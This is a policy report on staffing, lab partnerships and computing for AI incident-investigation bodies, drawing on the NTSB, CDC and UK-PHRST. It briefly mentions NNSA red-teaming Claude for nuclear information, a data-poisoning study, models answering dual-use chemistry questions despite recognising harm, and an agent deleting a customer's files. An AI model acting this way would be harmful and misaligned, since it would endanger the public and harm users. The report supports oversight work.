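The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, trains outbreak investigators through a two-year fellowship called the Epidemic Intelligence Service. The fellowship had 95 officers in early 2026, according to the CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). More than half worked at CDC sites, and most of the others worked in state and local health departments.

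Officers go out when a health department or foreign ministry formally asks for help, and a specialist at headquarters supervises them. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) counted 807 of these investigations between 2005 and 2014, about 81 a year, with an average of two officers on each. Officers also deploy in other ways, and the CDC's web page *How We Serve*, archived in 2020, put the total at more than 200 deployments a year.

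About half the officers leave every summer, yet the service has lasted since 1951. The supervisors stay, and every investigation follows the same procedure, from a standard request form to a written report. This arrangement would suit an AI body whose staff serve two-year tours.

Britain set up the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. A government body, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), runs it jointly with a university, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM). The team began with £20 million for five years and aimed to deploy within 48 hours, according to LSHTM's *UK global health team ready to respond to disease outbreaks*. UKHSA's *Five years of the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team* (2021) records 23 deployments in those five years.

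Its teams are small. In 2017 it sent three people to Ethiopia for four weeks (Carmichael, 2021, *GOARN Deployments*). For the Ebola outbreak of June 2026 it assigned seven specialists, one working remotely (UKHSA, *UK Public Health Rapid Support Team deploys*).

Newman, in *UK Government's Public Health Support team for Public Health Emergencies*, credits the team's success partly to full-time staff with no other "day job". Newman directs the team, so this is an insider's view. Between outbreaks, the core staff do research and train health workers abroad. Reservists who work elsewhere in public health join under agreements with their employers.

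The team does much of its preparation before any request arrives. UK-PHRST's *What does it take to deploy rapidly* describes medical checks, a five-day deployment course, ready-made kit and an approval procedure that government departments agreed in advance. UK-PHRST could send a mobile laboratory and three staff to St Helena for a hantavirus outbreak. An AI team's equivalent of the laboratory would be a set of isolated computers with its analysis software already installed.

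Delays still happen, and Ipsos' *Exploratory Evaluation* (2024) traced some of them to the team's weak ties with the organisations it was meant to help. An AI team could have the same trouble with a developer whose engineers it had never met.

| Body | Staff | Cases or deployments a year | Speed | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 416 | More than 1,300 new US cases | Same day in the North Carolina crash | Legal power |
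| CSB | 42 | 6 | Not counted in its annual report | Legal power |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | 95 officers | About 81 investigations (2005–2014) | Depends on a formal request | By invitation |
| UK-PHRST | Full-time core plus reservists | Five or six on average | 48-hour aim | By invitation |

### What lets them start quickly

Both American boards can enter an accident site, inspect records and issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence). The disease teams depend on invitations, as do UK AISI and the American centre. But a health department that calls for help usually wants the cause found, while a company whose model has done harm may not. American law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist, and an AI body would benefit from similar protection.

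A team with a settled method doesn't have to spend its first day deciding how to work. NTSB specialists know before they leave home which part of the accident they will each investigate, so the investigator in charge doesn't have to design the investigation on the way.

Small cases keep staff in practice between major accidents. In the year to September 2025, the NTSB's aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined a probable cause, about ten for each of its 118 full-time-equivalent staff. An investigator often handles a light aircraft crash alone. The agency's photography and video staff joined eight major investigations that year, so a specialist who worked only on major accidents would get little practice.

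Former members add to a standing team's capacity. The Epidemic Intelligence Service has 4,175 alumni, including more than a third of current state epidemiologists. An officer sent to a state health department may well find that the person in charge there is a former officer who knows the method and can start without an explanation.

### Evidence on servers and failures in many places

An AI team will seldom need to travel, because most of its evidence is on the developer's servers. The nearest equivalent is the NTSB's flight recorder specialists, who assemble at headquarters. How quickly an AI team can deploy depends on how quickly the company opens its records.

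That evidence can also disappear faster than wreckage, because companies routinely delete old logs and replace model versions. Within an hour of the first call, the duty officer should therefore ask the developer to keep the logs, the instructions the model received and the exact version that was running. A standard letter would make this easy, but the developer could refuse unless the team had legal power to compel it.

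One faulty AI model can cause harm in several countries on the same day, while a plane crash has a single site. Disease investigators have a better method for this than crash investigators, because they compare cases to find a common source. Twelve CDC officers worked on a 2012 outbreak of fungal meningitis in patients who had received contaminated steroid injections. AI investigators could similarly compare failures to see whether they all involved the same model version or the same connected software.

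Investigating widespread failures also takes more people. In 2014, 46 officers worked on Ebola investigations, more than a quarter of the roughly 160 then serving. The same share of a technical staff of 30 would be eight or nine people.

The United States has tried a version of the NTSB for software. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, had part-time members from government and industry and could not issue subpoenas. It still produced a harshly critical report on Microsoft's security failures in 2024, with the company's cooperation. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A board like this can do good work when a company cooperates, but a team that a department can dismiss at any time is a poor basis for a crisis plan.

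### Proposals for an AI investigation body

The CAISI+ plan would combine testing and emergency work in one organisation, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes putting inspectors inside AI companies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would grant broader powers. It would require developers to give the Energy Department code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill is about evaluating advanced systems, but an investigation team would need much the same access.

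The main design choice is whether investigators should belong to the body that tests models. If UK AISI had tested a model before release and missed the fault, its investigators would be examining their colleagues' work. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated them in 1974. A separate AI board with the CSB's 42 staff would cost about $19 million a year at IFP's rate, nearly twice the American centre's regular budget. It would also compete with the centre for the same people.

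For now, it would be more practical to keep the team inside the technical body and give it a legal right to logs. An outside reviewer could lead any investigation involving a model that the body had previously tested.

### A duty rota for 30 technical staff

Suppose a body with 30 technical staff, about the size of the American centre, wants to be able to send out a team of five at any time. The team might have a lead investigator, a log analyst, a model evaluator, a security engineer and a specialist in the affected field.

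Five people on call are not enough. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, unreachable or barred by a conflict of interest, all five will be available only 59 per cent of the time. With seven on call, at least five will be available 97 per cent of the time. Each of the 30 people would then be on call for about 12 weeks a year.

People on call can still do ordinary work, provided they can drop it. We assume that in each duty week a person spends one day on handover, drills and small cases, and gets another day off in return for being reachable at night and at the weekend.

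| Arrangement | Ordinary work lost each year | Share of 6,600 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven on call, two days lost per duty week | 728 days | 11% |
| Five full-time investigators | 1,100 days | 17% |
| Seven full-time investigators | 1,540 days | 23% |

The rota costs the same as 3.3 full-time employees, about $1.2 million at the earlier daily rate. Five full-time investigators would cost more, and because of leave, all five would be at work on fewer than half of weekdays. At UK AISI, which has about 100 technical staff, the same seven-person rota would take only 3 per cent of staff time.

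Launching an investigation takes extra staff time. A team of five working for six and a half weeks, the length of the Hugging Face investigation, would use about 163 person-days, or 2.5 per cent of the year's work. If the case also needed round-the-clock cover, those five people could keep only one person on duty at a time.

People with rare skills can be on call for much longer than the average of 12 weeks a year. If only three of the 30 can analyse attack logs and one of them must always be on call, each is on call for about 17 weeks. If one resigns, the other two must cover 26 weeks each and may soon leave as well. Training three more people, for a total of six, would reduce each person's share to under nine weeks.

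A lead investigator is harder to find, because few AI testers have run an investigation and none has the 25 years' experience of the NTSB's lead in North Carolina. The body could hire one person from an accident board or a company that investigates cyber attacks, who would then train the others.

### Too few cases or too many

If serious AI incidents happen once a year, most of the staff will never work on one. Someone who stays for two years has a 31 per cent chance of working on at least one of the two incidents in that time. The duty team should therefore take a small case every week, such as an agent that deleted a customer's files. With two people on each case, each staff member would work on three or four a year.

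The body would need a supply of such cases. Since 2020 a federal rule has required companies to report serious chemical accidents to the CSB, which received more than 555 reports in the rule's first five and a half years. Until an AI body has a similar rule that covers minor incidents, it could use incidents that companies have made public and odd results from its own tests.

Serious cases could also become too frequent. Eight a year, each lasting six and a half weeks, would keep one team of five busy all year. If two cases overlapped, ten people would be away and the other 20 would each be on call about every third week. The body would then have to turn cases away, and should decide in advance which to accept. It could prioritize cases involving deaths, damage to critical infrastructure or faults in widely used models.

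The CSB publishes short summaries of incidents that it lacks the staff to investigate. In 2025 it published three volumes covering 81 incidents. An AI body that did the same might help testers elsewhere recognise a fault they had already seen.

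## Borrowing staff and facilities from national laboratories and universities

Some investigations need a scientist for whom a small AI body would never have enough regular work. For example, if a model seems to have helped someone design a nuclear weapon, a weapons physicist has to judge its answers on a secure network, because the correct answers are classified. The American AI centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so it would have to borrow both the physicist and the network.

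### What the American laboratories have

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency. Their computers can simulate nuclear reactions, weapons effects and energy systems at a scale nobody else can match, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. Investigators could use such simulations to check whether a design from an AI model would work.

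The laboratories also have experience running a company's model on a classified network. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on a classified supercomputer that researchers at the other NNSA laboratories can also use. In an earlier project with OpenAI, Los Alamos planned to measure how much ChatGPT-4o helped people carry out a harmless biology procedure. An AI body without a biology laboratory cannot run that kind of test.

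In the power-grid crisis described earlier, the laboratories could supply people who already combine expertise in AI and power grids. Energy officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026).

It is less clear how many people the laboratories could spare. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tested frontier models on problems from their own fields in a single event, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science*. They can recognise wrong answers on subjects such as plutonium, but one event is not enough training in model evaluation. LawAI found that the laboratories' AI teams were small and overextended. An AI body should therefore plan to borrow specialists in the affected field and supply the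 model testers itself.

Most of the laboratories belong to a wider group called federally funded research and development centres, which work for government agencies under long-term agreements. The non-profits MITRE and RAND each run several. These centres can see confidential government and company data that ordinary contractors cannot, and they must stay free of conflicts of interest. In return, they may not compete with private companies, so a lawyer may ask why a commercial testing firm could not do the job.

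### Nuclear testing with Anthropic

In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether they could get Anthropic's Claude models to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation was about building weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations automatically. In a test on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

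The second result is weaker than it sounds. The classifier's overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent, which implies that about 73 per cent of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to 3.7 per cent of harmless conversations. In real use, this classifier did flag some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East.

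For surge planning, the list matters more than the classifier. NNSA wrote it at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it, so people without access to weapons secrets could do much of the work. An AI body could ask the laboratories to write similar lists for chemical weapons, pathogens and power grids. It should ask before a crisis, because Anthropic and NNSA took about 16 months to get from the first tests to a working classifier.

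Politics can interrupt such work. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and that the Energy Department began reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. According to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026), federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. It is unclear whether the nuclear testing survived the review. A planner should ask each laboratory which developers' models it may currently run.

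### The TRAINS Taskforce

The American centre's main link to the laboratories is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories were founding members. Each member agreed to lend expertise, equipment and other resources for joint tests and risk assessments, according to NIST.

TRAINS could also save time in getting access to models. The centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing on classified systems and let evaluators from across government take part through the taskforce, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. So a laboratory scientist might not need separate permission from those three companies.

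The taskforce was still operating in spring 2026. In March, NIST (2026) listed its members as the centre, the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and in May it described the taskforce as still expanding. In June, Trump cancelled the Biden administration's AI memorandum, which the centre had cited as a basis for the taskforce. The centre can convene other agencies without the memorandum, but there is no public evidence of the taskforce's activity after May.

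Its results are also hard to judge because it has not published any joint assessments. To find out how much of the network remains, the centre's acting director could ask each of the ten laboratories to name its representative and two people it could lend within a week, and any laboratory that takes a month to reply should be left out of the crisis plan.

### The DualChem chemistry test

The centre's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions that evaluators can use straight away. The questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, all with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even when models recognised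 that a question could have harmful uses, they usually answered it.

The margin of error on 600 questions is about four percentage points, so the gap between the best models and the typical ones is too large to be explained by sampling error. But the score measures chemical knowledge. Testing whether a beginner could make something dangerous with a model's help would take an experiment like the one planned at Los Alamos.

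Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. If a new model caused alarm, the centre could run the test the same day and compare the score with 30 others. But it could not commission such a test during an emergency. DualChem came out 20 months after the government and Scale announced their research agreement in February 2025.

Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government chooses. A second test should be quicker to build, but the centre should still order it in a quiet period. The centre should also ask a laboratory to check any result that affects Meta or its competitors, because Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025.

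### NIST and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a White House programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In August 2026 the centre's parent agency, NIST, signed a memorandum with the Energy Department's Office of Science to collaborate on the programme in areas including biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST says its contribution is two projects with MITRE, each lasting two years. One aims to increase drone production tenfold, and the other is developing AI agents that detect cyber attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and repair the damage.

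NIST is spending $20 million to set up the two MITRE centres behind these projects, twice what Congress gives the AI centre each year. The cyber project's staff would be very useful in the power-grid crisis.

The memorandum gives the AI centre no right to borrow them, or anyone at an Energy laboratory. But the two agencies are still discussing further areas of work, so Arvind Raman, who heads both NIST and the AI centre, could propose emergency testing as one of them.

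### How a request reaches a laboratory

If the American centre wants three grid specialists from a Department of Energy laboratory, it must first find the right people and describe the task. The two agencies then need an agreement. The government's standard form has two parts, general terms and a separate order for each job, so the agencies can sign the general terms years in advance. Under the Economy Act, the centre must also record that no company could do the work as cheaply or conveniently.

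The next step is funding. A laboratory normally cannot start work for another agency until the funds arrive, because its contractor may not spend the Energy Department's own money on the job. Energy officials check that the work suits the laboratory and will not disrupt its programmes, then add the funds to the laboratory's contract. A manager can assign the three specialists only after that, and they still need accounts and permission to use the model.

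No public figures cover all these steps, so the times below are estimates.

| Stage | With nothing prepared | With an agreement signed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people and describing the task | 1–2 weeks | 1 day |
| Interagency agreement | 4–12 weeks | Already complete |
| Funding transfer | 2–6 weeks | 2–5 days |
| Approving the task and releasing staff | 1–3 weeks | 1–3 days |
| Accounts, clearance checks and model access | 2–8 weeks | 1–3 days |
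| Total if each stage waits for the last | 10–31 weeks | 5–12 days |

The second column assumes that the laboratory has already named the specialists and tested their accounts. That would give them 16 to 23 days to work in a four-week crisis, whereas with nothing prepared they would arrive after the crisis had ended.

The centre could shorten the wait further by leaving money in an open order. Assuming a rate of $2,500 per person per day, $150,000 would pay for three people for four weeks. Congress normally lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent, so the centre could carry the order over from one year to the next.

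Even when its help is paid for, a laboratory may put other work ahead of the AI centre's. The Genesis Mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories will lead 13 of the mission's projects. The weapons programmes also have deadlines. A laboratory director who has promised results to the Energy Department has good reason to offer the AI centre whoever is free. The agreement should therefore name the specialists, their deputies and the official who can take them off other work.

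The 2002 law that created the Department of Homeland Security lets the national laboratories treat its requests as equal to their other missions, while work for most other agencies must not interfere with those missions. If the emergency involves infrastructure, the quickest route may be for CISA, which is part of the department, to request the specialists and share them with the AI centre.

### The British laboratories

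UK AISI can turn to four institutions, which need different arrangements:

| Institution | What it could lend | Arrangement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Experts in chemical and biological weapons, and secure laboratories | Memorandum with the Ministry of Defence | Military work comes first |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) | Nuclear weapons scientists | Memorandum with the Ministry of Defence | Very few people, busy with a new warhead |
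| National Physical Laboratory | Specialists in measurement and test design | Paid order | Few experts in AI misuse |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI and security researchers, and contacts in universities | Grant or contract | A charity with no duty to respond |

Dstl is the most useful of these for a surge. Its scientists at Porton Down identified the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018, so they have worked on an urgent case while ministers waited for results. In February 2025 the government said that UK AISI would work with Dstl on the risks of frontier AI. Departments do not need a commercial contract to work for each other, and Dstl's staff normally hold at least Security Check clearance. UK AISI could probably have help within a week if a memorandum and named people were already in place; otherwise, three to eight weeks is a reasonable guess.

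AWE is harder to borrow from because its specialists are scarce and their knowledge is among the most secret in government. UK AISI should ask them to spend a few hours reading a model's answers at AWE's site. The National Physical Laboratory could check whether two teams that run the same test get the same result.

The Turing Institute's usefulness is less certain. In 2025 ministers pressed it to focus on defence and security, which brought its work closer to UK AISI's but also unsettled its staff. UK AISI should make agreements with individual researchers there as well as with the institute.

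### Universities

Universities have far more AI researchers than any government laboratory, including many non-citizens who could not get an American clearance. Universities are best suited to unclassified work that a technical body can divide among several teams. For example, checking whether ten models share a fault takes about 3,000 runs, by the earlier estimate. Ten university groups could each take one model and run it 300 times, provided they all used the same instructions and software.

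The AI Security Institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. An early round offered up to £200,000 a project, and £15 million would pay for 75 teams at that size. Grants are too slow for an emergency, but they give the institute a list of teams whose work it has already seen. It could add a clause to each new grant requiring the team to do five days of urgent testing a year for an agreed fee. If a third of the 75 teams responded, the institute would get 125 team-days of testing.

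According to NIST, the American centre has research or data agreements with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois, and a consortium agreement with more than 290 organisations. These agreements cover things like private tests and data, but do not oblige professors to drop other work.

A new contract could easily take two to six months. Universities usually insist on the right to publish, partly because American export rules exempt open research. If a university accepts secrecy, it may have to keep some foreign students off the project. The centre could avoid much of the argument over publication by giving universities only work they can publish after a short delay, such as 30 days.

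Teaching also limits the time university staff can give. If a university teaches for 30 weeks a year, a crisis has a 58 per cent chance of starting during term. A lecturer who can spare two days a week provides eight days' work in a four-week crisis, compared with 20 from a full-time expert. Doctoral students and research staff are often easier to release, though someone senior still has to check their results.

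University researchers may also depend on the companies they would be testing. AI developers give academics grants, free computing and paid consulting work, and some professors have second jobs at these companies. The AI body should ask for a declaration of financial ties covering the whole research group, because a professor who owns no shares in a developer may still rely on it to pay students. A group with ties to one developer could still test another company's models.

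Some universities run separate research centres that avoid several of these problems. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded centre that works mainly for the War Department. In 2023 it formed a team to respond to AI security incidents. Its staff have no classes to teach, and many can do classified work. If the evidence is classified, the American AI centre should approach such places before ordinary university departments.

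### Moving the centre into the Energy Department

Some members of Congress have considered moving the American centre to the Energy, War or State Department. Transformer reports that they worry that the centre's safety work conflicts with the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

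The centre is not close to being moved. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only commission a study of moving it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The draft Great American AI Act would also keep the centre in that department, but would have it license the organisations that audit frontier developers.

The strongest argument for moving the centre to the Department of Energy is speed. The department can direct its laboratories through their existing contracts, so the centre would not need an interagency agreement or most of the funding transfer. On the estimates above, that saves six to 18 weeks, but finding people, releasing them and arranging access would still take four to 13 weeks without preparation. With an agreement signed in advance, specialists can start work in five to 12 days, and the centre does not have to move.

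The move would not end the conflict over economic growth either, because the Energy Department also promotes AI. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are providing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). The centre would test models from companies that support one of its department's largest programmes.

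The Energy Department is also the wrong place for much of the recent work. The Mythos, Fable and Hugging Face cases all concerned hacking, and the government's main cyber specialists are at the NSA and CISA. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' cyber skills, in consultation with the Commerce Department through NIST. If the centre left NIST, it would have to negotiate a new place in that process.

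Moving would also take staff time, and if a fifth of the centre's roughly 30 staff resigned, it would lose six people. The case for moving would be stronger if Congress wanted the centre to concentrate on nuclear and biological risks and gave it a much larger budget. Congress could do more for emergencies by passing a short law that gave the centre's requests the same standing at the laboratories as those from Homeland Security.

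## Getting emergency computing power

Specialists on loan from a laboratory still need computers to run the model they are testing. The government can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but a closed model usually stays on the developer's machines, so spare government chips are of little use for testing it. A planner needs to know how many chips the technical body could get within a day and how much use of its closed models each developer would allow.

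### What UK AISI can use

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, in the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputing programme. That figure covers whole machines, which it shares with many other users. The AI Research Resource gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free use of AI supercomputers. In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that Isambard-AI in Bristol had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge had about 1,024 Intel chips, according to Parallel Parliament. The government is also funding Zenith, a supercomputer in Cambridge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026). The next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is not due until 2027.

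UK AISI already uses Isambard-AI to study the risks of advanced AI, as the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) reports. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes one such project, a study of data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Some of UK AISI's staff therefore know how to use the machine, which could save days in a crisis.

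It is unclear how many chips UK AISI could get in an emergency. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises it "dedicated" access but gives no number, and acknowledges that researchers routinely request more time on public systems than is available. Priority might only move UK AISI's next job to the front of the queue, where it could still wait days for running jobs to finish. UK AISI should agree with each operator how many chips it can take at once, whether the operator will stop other users' work, and who can order this outside working hours. The Prime Minister has since broken up the department that made the promise, so UK AISI should also get it confirmed in writing.

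Dawn may be a poor substitute if Isambard-AI is full, because software written for Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips often needs changes before it runs on Dawn's Intel chips. UK AISI should try its tests on both machines in a quiet week.

The government also plans to add commercial cloud computing, partly to meet sudden peaks in demand. It first told suppliers about the purchase in September 2025, in a notice on the official procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). It wanted some reserved capacity, with an option to scale up. In a later notice on the site, it was still looking for a single supplier. Credits for existing cloud services can arrive faster. *Cloud access call* (2026) describes a pilot that offered small companies up to £400,000 of credits per project. Applications closed on 24 July, and projects were expected to join in August.

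### What the American centre can use

The American centre probably relies more on partners' computers. A 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo recommended using NIST's ties with the Energy Department's laboratories to get temporary access to classified computers. Ten of those laboratories had already agreed, through the TRAINS Taskforce, to lend equipment as well as staff.

For unclassified work, the National AI Research Resource gives American researchers access to computing from partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It began as a pilot in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation is now making it permanent, with an operations centre to support users, as Government Executive (2026) reported. Because the resource serves researchers, the AI centre might get access most easily through a university that already has an allocation.

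The centre could also rent chips. If it spent its $10 million in the proportions IFP assumes, about $680,000 a year would go on computing. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would buy about 226,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 26 chips all year. Any cloud credits would add to this. The centre should keep a list of its credits with their balances and expiry dates, and check whether each provider's terms allow simulated cyber attacks. It should not count on the credits that AI companies have promised to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission.

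### Open-weight and closed models

Staff can test an open-weight model once they have copied its weights to a machine and loaded them. They should keep copies of the most widely used models on their own disks, because the site they normally download from may be part of the emergency, as Hugging Face was in July.

A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer decides how many requests it will accept at once. The testing agreement should therefore set a higher limit for emergencies and name an engineer who can switch it on. The body still needs ordinary servers to hold the simulated networks and record the results.

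A developer can also install a closed model on a government machine, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. That gives testers much more control, but the government then has to protect the weights from theft.

### A worked example: 10,000 attempts

Suppose a body wants to run an open-weight model on 1,000 tasks, ten times each. Each attempt takes two hours, and a set of eight chips can run 50 attempts at once. These inputs are illustrative.

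The 10,000 attempts would take 20,000 hours if run one after another. One set of eight chips, running 50 attempts at once, would finish in 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. Ten sets would finish in 40 hours and need 80 chips, about 1.5 per cent of Isambard-AI. Both options use 3,200 chip-hours, which cost $9,600 at $3 per chip-hour. The smallest ordinary award on Isambard-AI gives up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. That is enough to run the test three times.

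The total rises quickly if the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Chip-hours | Time on ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 40 hours |
| A larger model that needs 16 chips per set | 6,400 | 40 hours, on 160 chips |
| Only ten attempts at once on each set | 16,000 | 200 hours |
| 100 attempts at each task, to catch rare behaviour | 32,000 | 400 hours |
| 20 hours per attempt | 32,000 | 400 hours |
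| Ten models instead of one | 32,000 | 400 hours |

The effects of these changes multiply. Ten large models, each making 20-hour attempts with only ten running at once, would take 3.2 million chip-hours. That would occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than three weeks, or cost $9.6 million, nearly the American centre's entire annual budget. The body should measure how long its attempts take and how many it can run at once during ordinary testing, because a guess could be wrong by a factor of ten.

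More chips help only up to a point, because staff still have to read the results. With 1,600 chips, all 10,000 attempts could run at once and finish in two hours. If staff then check one attempt in a hundred and spend 45 minutes on each, that takes 75 hours, or about a working week for two people.

If the model is closed, the developer's limit on simultaneous attempts matters more than the number of government chips. The same test would take 83 days with a limit of ten, but could finish in 40 hours with a limit of 500.

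### The COVID-19 consortium

The best precedent for getting a lot of computing power quickly is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which its organisers created in about a week. They describe how they did it in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022).

IBM began discussing the idea on 11 March 2020 and spent the following weekend talking to the national laboratories. On 17 March Darío Gil, the head of IBM Research, took it to Michael Kratsios, then the US government's chief technology officer. President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March. The first research proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later.

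The founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, two universities, NASA, the National Science Foundation, and the Energy Department and its laboratories. Each accepted a short statement that it would provide computing and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others, and they signed no formal legal agreements.

The COVID-19 HPC Consortium started with more than 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and had over 600 within months. It grew to 43 members, including centres in Britain, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. Its website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists 49,800 graphics chips. That is nine times as many as Isambard-AI has, though the consortium's chips were older and less powerful.

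Researchers applied through an online system that the National Science Foundation already used for almost 2,000 requests a year. Scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit, technical feasibility and need for a supercomputer, as well as the team's experience and the amount of computing required. A second committee, of the machines' owners, matched the successful proposals to suitable computers. The researchers then went through the host's normal approval process, which typically took a day or two, faster than the organisers had expected.

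By late 2021 the reviewers had considered more than 200 proposals, and over 115 projects had received support. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three existing drugs that reduced the live virus's ability to infect cells. Duke University researchers modelled how two patients could share a ventilator, and used the results to apply for emergency approval. A team in San Diego published forecasts of hospital demand for each California county.

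Brase and colleagues still describe the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as mixed. Projects on patient care, which could have helped soonest, did less well than basic science. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data and had weak links with hospitals. The organisers had reason to present their work favourably, which makes this admission more credible. They also never connected the members' accounting systems, so they lacked good records of how much computing the projects used.

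The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges that moving machines and staff to pandemic work delayed other research.

### The plans for a permanent reserve

In December 2020, *America needs a National Guard for scientists* (Gil, 2020) proposed expanding the consortium into the Science Readiness Reserves, a body of volunteer scientists who would prepare for disasters together, with separate reserves for computing, genetic sequencing and other technologies. The closest result seems to be the International Science Reserve, a network that the New York Academy of Sciences runs and IBM helped to start.

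In October 2021 the US National Science and Technology Council published a design for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, modelled partly on the merchant ships that the military can call on in wartime. A permanent office would sign agreements with computer owners, define what counts as an emergency and hold at least one exercise a year. The office would cost $2 million a year, and the software connecting the computers another $2 million.

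Participating agencies would also buy about 20 per cent more computing than they normally need. Ordinary researchers would use the extra capacity until an emergency, when the owner would give the agencies a much larger share of the machine. This would suit UK AISI well. A fifth of Isambard-AI is about 1,090 chips, enough to finish the worked example in four hours.

The National Strategic Computing Reserve got as far as a pilot office. In August 2024 it brought 20 experts together to discuss an imaginary gas leak and volcanic eruption. Cohen and Patel wrote in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024) that the reserve was "not yet an operational entity" and that nobody had decided how serious a crisis should be to activate it. The participants thought their agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly. Getting legal authority to share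 machines was harder and could take months, even in a crisis.

The pilot's official page, from the federal computing research programme NITRD, lists no activity after a workshop in March 2025. The pilot's members include the Defense and Energy Departments but not the Commerce Department. The American AI centre could ask to join, but it should not include the reserve in a crisis plan until an exercise has delivered working accounts.

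### Why an AI crisis would be harder

The consortium is good evidence that owners of large computers can open them to outsiders within days. An AI body could be faster in some respects, because its own staff would do the work and would not compete for computer time with 200 other teams. But the consortium worked under unusually favourable conditions.

Members helped willingly in March 2020, when everyone wanted the same thing and they could stop without breaking a contract. In an AI emergency, the companies might need their chips to check their own models. When the government asked for advice on the reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise similarly warned that a crisis could disrupt the machines the reserve depended on. It also argued that members should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need. The simplest way to achieve this would be a paid contract that guarantees a set number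 of chips.

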